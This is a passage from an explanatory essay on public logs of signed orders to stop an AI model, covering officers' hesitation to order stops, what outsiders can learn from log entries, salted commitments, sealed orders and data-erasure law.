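| Complaints from civilians | +57 | 41 |
| Arrests for disorderly conduct | −128 | 277 |

The standard error measures how much chance could have affected an estimate. The data are consistent with anything from about 97 fewer to 245 more uses of force, so the trial can't rule out a modest improvement, but it gives no reason to expect a large one.

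Yokum and colleagues consider several explanations for finding no effect. Officers may have stopped noticing the cameras. Bystanders' phones and street cameras may already have recorded so much that one more camera made no difference. Officers without cameras often worked beside officers who wore them, which could have hidden an effect, although neither group's behaviour changed noticeably after the cameras arrived. It seems unlikely that officers were failing to switch the cameras on, because they recorded at least as many videos as calls on 98% of days in 2016.

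The second condition, that someone notices, may also not have been met. Officers with cameras each uploaded about 665 videos a year, averaging 11 minutes each. That is roughly 122 hours per officer, or 145,000 hours a year for the group, far more than supervisors could watch. An officer could reasonably expect that nobody would look at a video unless someone complained. Arden's log has eight entries a year, so its readers can look at every one.

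The Washington result applies best to open abuse. When a police officer uses force, the person he uses it on and often bystanders see it, so the camera adds another record of something people already know about. An unjustified stop is similarly visible to clients. The trial is weaker evidence about secret key changes, which clients could not see without the log.

Both trials studied large numbers of fairly junior staff whose employers could discipline them. Neither included anyone like the Secretary of Homeland Security, and a foreign state has even less in common with a nurse who looks up a neighbour's records.

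Website certificates offer a more direct comparison for punishment, since browser makers can reject an authority's certificates without going to court. DigiNotar's rapid bankruptcy shows how severe the punishment can be when the people who rely on an authority can stop doing so. It doesn't show that logging deters misuse, because the false certificates weren't in any public log. Arden's 400 clients could also take their business elsewhere, though more slowly, but the users of a model that the Secretary has stopped can't choose a different authority.

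### Officers who hesitate

A log could also discourage stops that ought to happen. Suppose an Arden officer sees a few odd payments on Tuesday and can't yet tell whether the model is faulty. From the clients' point of view, she should stop it if

p × H > (1 − p) × C

where p is the chance that the fault is real, H is the harm that a stop would prevent, and C is the cost of a needless outage. If H is 100 and C is 10, a stop is worthwhile as soon as p exceeds 9%.

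The officer also fears for herself, because a needless stop will leave her name on a public list that nobody can edit and that 400 angry clients will read. If this fear adds 90 to C, C rises to 100 and she waits until p exceeds 50% before ordering a stop. Until then, every real fault that she suspects with a confidence between 9% and 50% continues.

The log makes this worse because a needless stop creates a permanent entry, while a failure to stop creates none.

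Failures to stop AI systems already seem common. Perez had two language models classify 1,213 reported incidents of harm from AI and checked many of the difficult cases himself. Nobody stopped the system in 972 of the incidents, including 340 where a stop was available. These numbers don't show that anyone held back out of fear of blame. The incidents also come from a database of things that went wrong, which will miss many stops that prevented harm.

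People can fail to stop a machine even when the decision is easy. Perez describes a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator near Boston in February 2026, with his shirt tightening around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none pressed the marked stop button, although anyone was allowed to. He died ten days later. People may also hesitate to stop an AI system, because it is harder to judge than an escalator and the stop order carries a signature.

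The body-camera trial provides weak reassurance that recording doesn't make people timid. If it did, officers with cameras might have made fewer arrests or issued fewer tickets, but Yokum and colleagues found no clear change in such activities. However, those officers weren't named on a public list, and an arrest rarely affects as many parties as a stop command that cuts off 400 companies.

### Protecting the signer

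The law could bar clients and employers from punishing anyone who orders a stop in good faith but turns out to be wrong. The AI Kill Switch Act has no such protection. Under the Act, the department considers a company's good-faith efforts when it sets a fine, but the Act doesn't mention the employee who decides to shut a model down.

Such protection would also weaken deterrence, because an abuser will claim good faith too. If it lowered the chance of punishment in the original example from 50% to 30%, the overall chance would fall from 34% to 21%. The law could limit this effect by excluding anyone who knew that the stated ground was false, and the hash of the evidence in the log would help a court decide whether they knew. For a model like Arden's, the law could also protect only stops, since a needless stop usually does less harm than a reckless restart. Legal protection would not stop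 clients from thinking badly of the officer.

Collective signing makes it harder for clients to blame individual officers, because it produces one combined signature that hides who took part. If two of three officers sign, each has a two-in-three chance of being a signer, so a client can't fairly blame any one of them. An investigator who sees only the log can't identify the signers either. The officers would also lose their best check on stolen keys, since the log would no longer show whose key was used. Sharing responsibility may also make a stop less likely if each officer waits for the others to act.

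Delayed naming looks like the better compromise for company staff. The log would publish the stop at once without names, but the regulator would know immediately who had signed it and could punish abuse without waiting. The public would learn the names after a review, perhaps 90 days later, when it is clearer whether the fault was real. An officer who made a reasonable mistake would then be named alongside the evidence that explains it. Arden has only three officers, though, so its clients might still guess who signed before the names are published.

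The 90-day delay in publishing names is much less appropriate for government officials. Their punishment may depend on voters and Congress, and the delay can keep a name from the public until after an election. The Secretary also holds a public office, so the log should name her immediately, even if it withholds the names of the staff who advised her.

None of these remedies addresses the lack of a log entry when an officer fails to order a stop. Arden could log every formal stop request that its officers turn down, with the reason. An officer who ignored a good warning would then face the same scrutiny as one who acted on a bad warning. If the officer in the example gave both kinds of blame the same weight, 90, her threshold would fall from 50% to about 34%. That is still well above 9%, so Arden would also need legal protection or delayed naming.

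## What does a public log reveal, and can that be limited?

Withholding an officer's name for 90 days hides only that field. Anyone can read the rest of the entry, including people who want to profit from Arden's trouble. Even an entry with no readable text helps them, because the log grows by one entry and the witnesses date the new tree head, which shows that something was logged and roughly when.

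### What strangers could do with an entry

Suppose Arden logged only a hash for each order. The log grows from three entries to four on 3 March, and to five on 5 March. Arden makes about eight entries a year, so two in three days probably mean a stop and a restart. Anyone who knows the log is Arden's can infer that Arden had an incident, when it began and roughly how long it lasted. Readable entries would also show which systems and keys were involved.

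| Fact | Who could use it | How |
|---|---|---|
| An incident has happened | A rival | Phones Arden's clients the same afternoon and offers to take over their payments |
| When it began | A trader | Sells shares in Arden, or in a client that depends on it, before the news spreads |
| Which company had it | An attacker | Looks for the same fault at other companies that rent the same model |
| Which systems are off | A fraudster | Sends false invoices to clients whose staff are now paying by hand |
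| Who holds the keys | A blackmailer | Chooses which officers to bribe or threaten |

Logged key changes reveal weaknesses as well as names. Anyone who read entries 1 and 2 on 4 February could work out that Arden would be unable to sign a stop if one officer were kept away from her key until 10 February.

Outsiders learn some of these facts without a log. Arden's 400 clients notice within minutes that the model has stopped paying their suppliers. A log reveals much more when only Arden's own staff use the model.

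### How fast strangers read certificate logs

Strangers have been reading certificate logs for years, and researchers have measured how quickly they respond to new entries. Scheitle, Gasser and colleagues (2018), in *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem*, created 11 web addresses with random 12-character names and obtained a certificate for each. They published the names nowhere else, so a stranger could learn of them only from the logs. They also ran the name server for these addresses, so they could see every attempt to look one up.

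The first lookups came between 73 seconds and about three minutes after each certificate appeared in a log. Nine of the addresses received their first web connection within about one to two hours, and the other two after more than nine days. One machine, in a network known for ignoring abuse complaints, tried 30 ports, the numbered openings through which a computer offers its services.

Eleven addresses are a small sample, and some of the readers were probably harmless. One regular visitor was a company that sells information about online threats. But none of the machines that connected identified itself the way research scanners usually do.

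The names in the logs also showed what each server was for. Scheitle and colleagues counted 8.6 million names beginning with "webmail", 256,000 with "dev" and 158,000 with "admin". They combined common labels like these with known domains to make 210.7 million plausible addresses. About 18.8 million of these existed, and a large public database listed only 1.1 million of those. Similarly, readers who saw entries for "payments-ireland" and "payments-spain" in Arden's log could guess that "payments-france" existed and look for it.

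Kondracki, So and Nikiforakis ran a much larger follow-up, *Uninvited Guests*, and found more hostile readers. They created 4,657 certificates over ten weeks and received 1.5 million web requests from 31,898 internet addresses. Fewer than 2% of these addresses also belonged to bots that scan the internet without using the logs, so the logs had attracted a largely separate group of visitors. They grouped the requests by the files requested and identified 105 malicious campaigns.

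They also used some names that suggested common web software, such as "wp-admin", and others that imitated well-known brands. More than twice as many internet addresses tried to log in to services such as remote administration on the software names as on the brand names. A readable reason in a stop order could similarly help attackers choose targets.

Attackers have also used this information outside experiments. *Root Causes 223* (Callan and Soroko, 2022), a podcast from the certificate company Sectigo, describes attackers who found new WordPress sites through the logs and installed malware before the owners secured them.

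Symantec once ran a log that hid the first part of each address, and others worked on a standard for doing so, but the practice didn't become part of Certificate Transparency. *SoK* (2023), a survey of transparency logs, reports that Certificate Transparency has no mechanism for removing sensitive details.

If strangers read Arden's log as quickly, delaying each entry by an hour would achieve little, because the repair in March took two days. Unlike a new website, which is open to attack as soon as it goes online, Arden's stopped model isn't running, so the companies most at risk are others that still run the same model with the same fault.

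### Three thousand guesses

Arden could log a hash of each order and keep the text to itself. Suppose an order names one of 20 systems, one of 3 actions and one of 50 reasons. There are then

20 × 3 × 50 = 3,000

possible orders. An attacker writes out all 3,000 in Arden's format, hashes each one and looks for the hash in the log. An ordinary laptop finishes in a fraction of a second. Nobody has broken SHA-256, because the attacker never has to work backwards from the hash.

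The usual remedy is a salt, a long random string that Arden adds to the text before hashing it:

logged value = H(salt || text)

With a salt of 32 random bytes, the attacker would have to try 2²⁵⁶ salts for each of the 3,000 texts. Arden can later publish the text and the salt, and anyone can then recompute the hash. Cryptographers call such a hash a commitment, because it hides the text and prevents Arden from replacing it.

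Two details could undo this protection. If the officers sign the bare text and the log shows their signatures, an attacker can test each guess against the signatures. The officers must therefore sign the text together with the salt. The tree can also leak a hash that Arden meant to keep private. The inclusion proof for entry 2 contains d, the leaf hash of Tuesday's stop order (entry 3), so a client entitled to see only entry 2 could test guesses about entry 3 against d. A salt inside entry 3 prevents this.

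If the log publishes salted hashes instead of the text of each order, monitors can no longer do most of their work. Their software can't check whether a restart goes beyond the stop it reverses, and readers can't judge the reason for the order. Officers who hold the salts can still check the log for orders they never signed.

Arden also has to save the text and the salt before it logs the hash. Valsorda follows a similar rule in his keyserver, because a lost original would look the same as one the operator was hiding.

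### Redaction receipts

Under Emirdag's draft format for AI agent records, which was due to expire on 15 October 2026, the company's software can remove a sensitive value and add a redaction receipt before the company signs the record. The receipt contains the field's location, the SHA-256 hash of the original value, the policy that required the redaction and the time. An investigator who later obtains the original value can check it against the hash.

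The receipt's format has no place for a salt and hashes each field separately. This makes guessing easier than in the earlier example, because the possibilities add up instead of multiplying. An attacker needs at most 20 + 3 + 50 = 73 guesses to recover the system, the action and the reason. A redacted ten-digit account number has ten billion possible values, which a modern graphics card can try in less than a minute. Giving every field its own salt would solve the problem and also let Arden reveal the action without exposing the reason.

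The draft requires at least one receipt in every record of a payment, so this weakness would affect most of what Arden's model does. Each record's time and agent identifier are outside the redacted part, so they also stay readable. Emirdag relies on restricted access instead, and a reader can check the chain of records without seeing their contents. That protects the redacted values from the public, but not from the custodian's employees.

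A receipt also sets no date for revealing the original, and nobody has to reveal it. Emirdag has a commercial interest in records held by an outside custodian. Her *Evidence Envelope Specification v0.1* (2026) describes the format as open and the custody infrastructure of her company, VERIDIC, as proprietary.

### Labels that outsiders can't compute

A salt hides an entry from the people it concerns as well as from strangers. Client 250 can't search the log for stops that cover it unless somebody sends it the salt for each new entry.

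Valsorda faced this problem with the email addresses in his keyserver. He replaced each address with the output of a verifiable random function, which works like a hash with a private and a public key. Only the holder of the private key can compute the output for an address, but anyone with the public key can check that it is the only correct output.

A stop order in Arden's log could list such labels in place of client names. Client 250 would ask the key holder for its label, check the proof that comes with it and search the log. Since each client has exactly one valid label, the key holder can't hide an entry from client 250 by giving it a false label. An outsider testing guesses has to request labels from the key holder one at a time, because he can't compute them himself, and the key holder can limit or refuse those requests.

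Because each client's label is fixed, if client 250 complains publicly about one stop, anyone can recognise its label in that entry and find all its other entries. Clients depend on the key holder to answer their requests. A journalist who wants to know which clients Arden stops most often can't find out from the log. Anyone who stole the private key could guess every client's label.

Larger directories of encryption keys, such as those of Apple, WhatsApp and Signal, have similar goals. Valsorda says their designs offer better privacy in some settings but are considerably more complex.

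### Hiding that anything happened

Salts and labels conceal an entry's contents, but not when it appeared. To hide the time, Arden could log one entry every hour, whether or not it had an order to record. Each entry would contain either a real order or filler, padded to the same length, with the signatures inside the commitment. The log would have 8,760 entries a year, and about eight of them would be real orders.

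A stop would still take effect at once, but a restart would wait up to an hour for its place in the log. The officers' software would have to open every entry to look for misused keys. Arden would also eventually have to open all the filler in public, so that readers could check that none of it was an order. This effort would achieve little for a payment service with 400 clients, since the clients see the outage themselves, but it makes more sense for an internal model.

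Arden could go further and publish only totals, for example that it made five stops in a year. Readers could compare companies and notice trends, but they could not find the thief's restart, because a total doesn't show which orders the officers had really signed. Frequent totals can also reveal individual events. If a daily count of stops across the industry rises from 41 to 42 on the day Arden's service fails, readers can infer that Arden made a stop without seeing the log entry.

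In a log that 500 companies share, a company could instead hide its name by using a group signature, which proves that some member of the group signed an entry without revealing which one. Readers would see a stop at one of the 500 companies, but they wouldn't know which one to ask about it.

A less drastic approach is to give different readers different access. The public might see only commitments and dates, while each client sees the stops that cover it, and the officers and the regulator see everything. Because they all check what they see against the same commitment, Arden can't give the regulator one reason and a client another for the same order. But restricting access shuts out people who might unexpectedly help, such as the person whose post first warned the public about the false certificates for 1.1.1.1.

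### How courts could account for sealed orders

The most complete design for combining secrecy with a public log concerns American surveillance orders. When police want data about a suspect from a technology company, a judge can approve the request in a sealed order and forbid the company to tell the suspect. The secrecy is meant to be temporary, but Stephen Smith, a federal judge who handled such requests, found that courts often forget to unseal the orders, so many stay secret permanently. He proposed publishing a cover sheet with a few general facts about each order.

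Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, replace the cover sheet with entries in an append-only public log.

1. The judge signs an order and immediately logs a commitment to it, with the date on which the seal expires. She can add other details if they are safe to publish.
2. The police send their request to the company and log a commitment to that request. They attach a proof that it matches the judge's order.
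3. The company hands over the data and logs a commitment to what it supplied, with a proof that this is what the order covered.
4. When the seal expires, anyone can ask for the order. The judge releases the text and the salt, and the public checks them against the commitment.

The proofs in steps 2 and 3 are zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. For example, the police can prove that the email address in their request is the one the judge approved without revealing the address. Anyone can check the proof, and police who changed the address after the judge signed could not produce a valid one.

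Even linking a request to a particular order might warn a suspect, so the police can prove that their request matches one of, say, the last 1,000 orders without revealing which one. In tests, each proof was 287 bytes, not counting the commitments it refers to. Creating a proof took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes, and checking it took at most about a third of a second.

The courts also publish statistics without pooling their files. Suppose Judge A has issued 7 orders and Judge B has issued 2. Each judge splits her number into three random-looking parts that add up to it and sends one part to each of three higher courts.

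| | Court 1 | Court 2 | Court 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 15 | −11 | 3 | 7 |
| Judge B | −4 | 9 | −3 | 2 |
| Total | 11 | −2 | 0 | 9 |

The higher courts announce only their totals, which add up to 9. Unless all three pool what they received, none of them learns that Judge A issued 7. The real design uses the twelve circuit courts of appeals and can also compute, for example, how many judges issued more than ten orders. In a simulation on one computer, the twelve courts' part of adding up figures from 1,000 judges took less than 20 seconds. Computations with a threshold took far longer, typically tens of minutes for a few hundred judges. Frankle and colleagues advise against publishing statistics too often, because readers could match a change in the figures to a particular investigation.

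Frankle and colleagues' design assumes that courts follow the procedure, while the police and the companies may cheat. In 2016, for example, the authorities arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to spy on a love interest. If only the police or only the company cheats, the other can report it. If they cheat together and log nothing, nobody can detect it from the log. Frankle and colleagues can then only hope that a judge will ask for the missing entries when the police use the data in court.

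### A sealed stop order

Suppose again that on Wednesday, 4 March, Arden stops the model for the 30 clients a fraudster has targeted. An open entry would show the fraudster which of his targets Arden had found, so Arden asks the regulator to approve a 30-day seal.

1. The officers sign the order with its salt and give the regulator a copy of both. The log shows a commitment, the word "stop" and the date 3 April.
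2. The enforcement point stops the model for the 30 clients. It logs a commitment to what it did, with a proof that the scope matches the order.
3. A later restart cites the sealed stop by its hash and includes a proof that it covers no other clients.
4. On 3 April, Arden publishes the text and the salt. If it doesn't, every reader can see that the entry is overdue, and the regulator can publish its own copy.

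Frankle and colleagues built proofs that two hidden values are equal. Step 3 needs a proof that every client on one hidden list is also on another. The team's software can in principle support proofs of other kinds of statement, but someone would have to write and test this one.

In Frankle's design, the police and the technology companies are separate organisations, so each can report the other. Arden's version loses this important check because Arden's officers sign the stop and its own enforcement point carries it out. The proof in step 2 therefore shows only that Arden's two statements agree. To learn whether the model is off for those clients, the regulator still needs evidence from the bank or the clients.

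The regulator takes the judge's place, and the public has to trust it to read each order before approving a seal. A regulator that approved every request would let Arden hide an unjustified stop for a month. The public also has to trust the one-time setup of the proof system, which produces secret random values that someone could use to forge proofs. Frankle and colleagues propose that several institutions run the setup together, which is safe as long as at least one of them destroys its share.

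Sealing a restart is harder to justify. A client that saw the model working while it was supposed to be off couldn't tell a sealed restart from an unlogged one, so its evidence against Arden would be weak until the seal expired. The log entry for a restart should therefore show publicly which stop it lifts and for whom, even if the reasons stay sealed. In the case of the 30 clients, Arden has to unseal the list when it restarts the model, or delay the restart until secrecy no longer matters.

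Governments could use the same method. If the US government had logged a cryptographic commitment to its unpublished directive against Anthropic's models in June 2026, that would have locked in the wording without revealing it.

### Permanent entries and the right to erasure

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation creates a problem for a record that nobody can delete. Under Article 17, people can ask an organisation to erase data about them, for example if it no longer needs the data or processed it unlawfully. The right has exceptions, including for data the organisation needs to meet a legal duty or to bring or defend a legal claim.

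Arden's log can contain personal data even without names. K1 belongs to one officer, and anyone who knows this can connect her with every order she has signed. A hospital's log could reveal more. An entry that stops the drug pump at bed 12 at two in the morning contains health information about the patient. If the hospital deleted the entry, readers' consistency checks would fail, just as they would after tampering.

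Personal data is usually kept in an ordinary database, and only a salted hash of it is logged. When a hospital has to erase a record, it deletes the text and every copy of the salt. The hash stays in the log, so all the proofs still work, but nobody can link the hash to the patient by guessing the deleted text. If the hash were unsalted, anyone could still test whether it matched a guess such as "bed 12".

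Valsorda handles deletion requests by no longer giving out the label for the person's email address. Without the label, others can't find her entries or learn that she used the service. Someone who saved the label earlier can still recognise her old entries, but the operator adds no new ones. This is weaker than destroying a salt, since the operator keeps the private key and could compute the label again.

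Whether a leftover hash legally counts as personal data may depend on who could still link it to someone. No method can recall text that readers have already copied, so the hospital has to keep patients' details out of the entry from the start. It can't safely seal them for 30 days and then publish them.

Erasure can also help an abuser. An officer who once stopped the model as a favour to a competitor might ask Arden to delete the record that connects her with K1. The exception for legal claims may protect that record if a client has already sued, but it helps less if nobody has discovered the abuse. Arden could give the regulator the list of who held each key and fix a date for deleting it, perhaps ten years after the officer's last order. After the deletion, readers could still check that two authorised keys had signed an order, but not who had held them.

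Someone could also put personal data in the log on purpose. Valsorda stores only hashes of his users' encryption keys, because a user could otherwise disguise an offensive message as a key and the operator could never remove it. Arden's log is more vulnerable to this abuse because it accepts even a faulty order if one valid key has signed it. Someone who stole K1 could write an officer's home address in the reason field. Accepting only reasons and scopes from fixed lists would prevent this.
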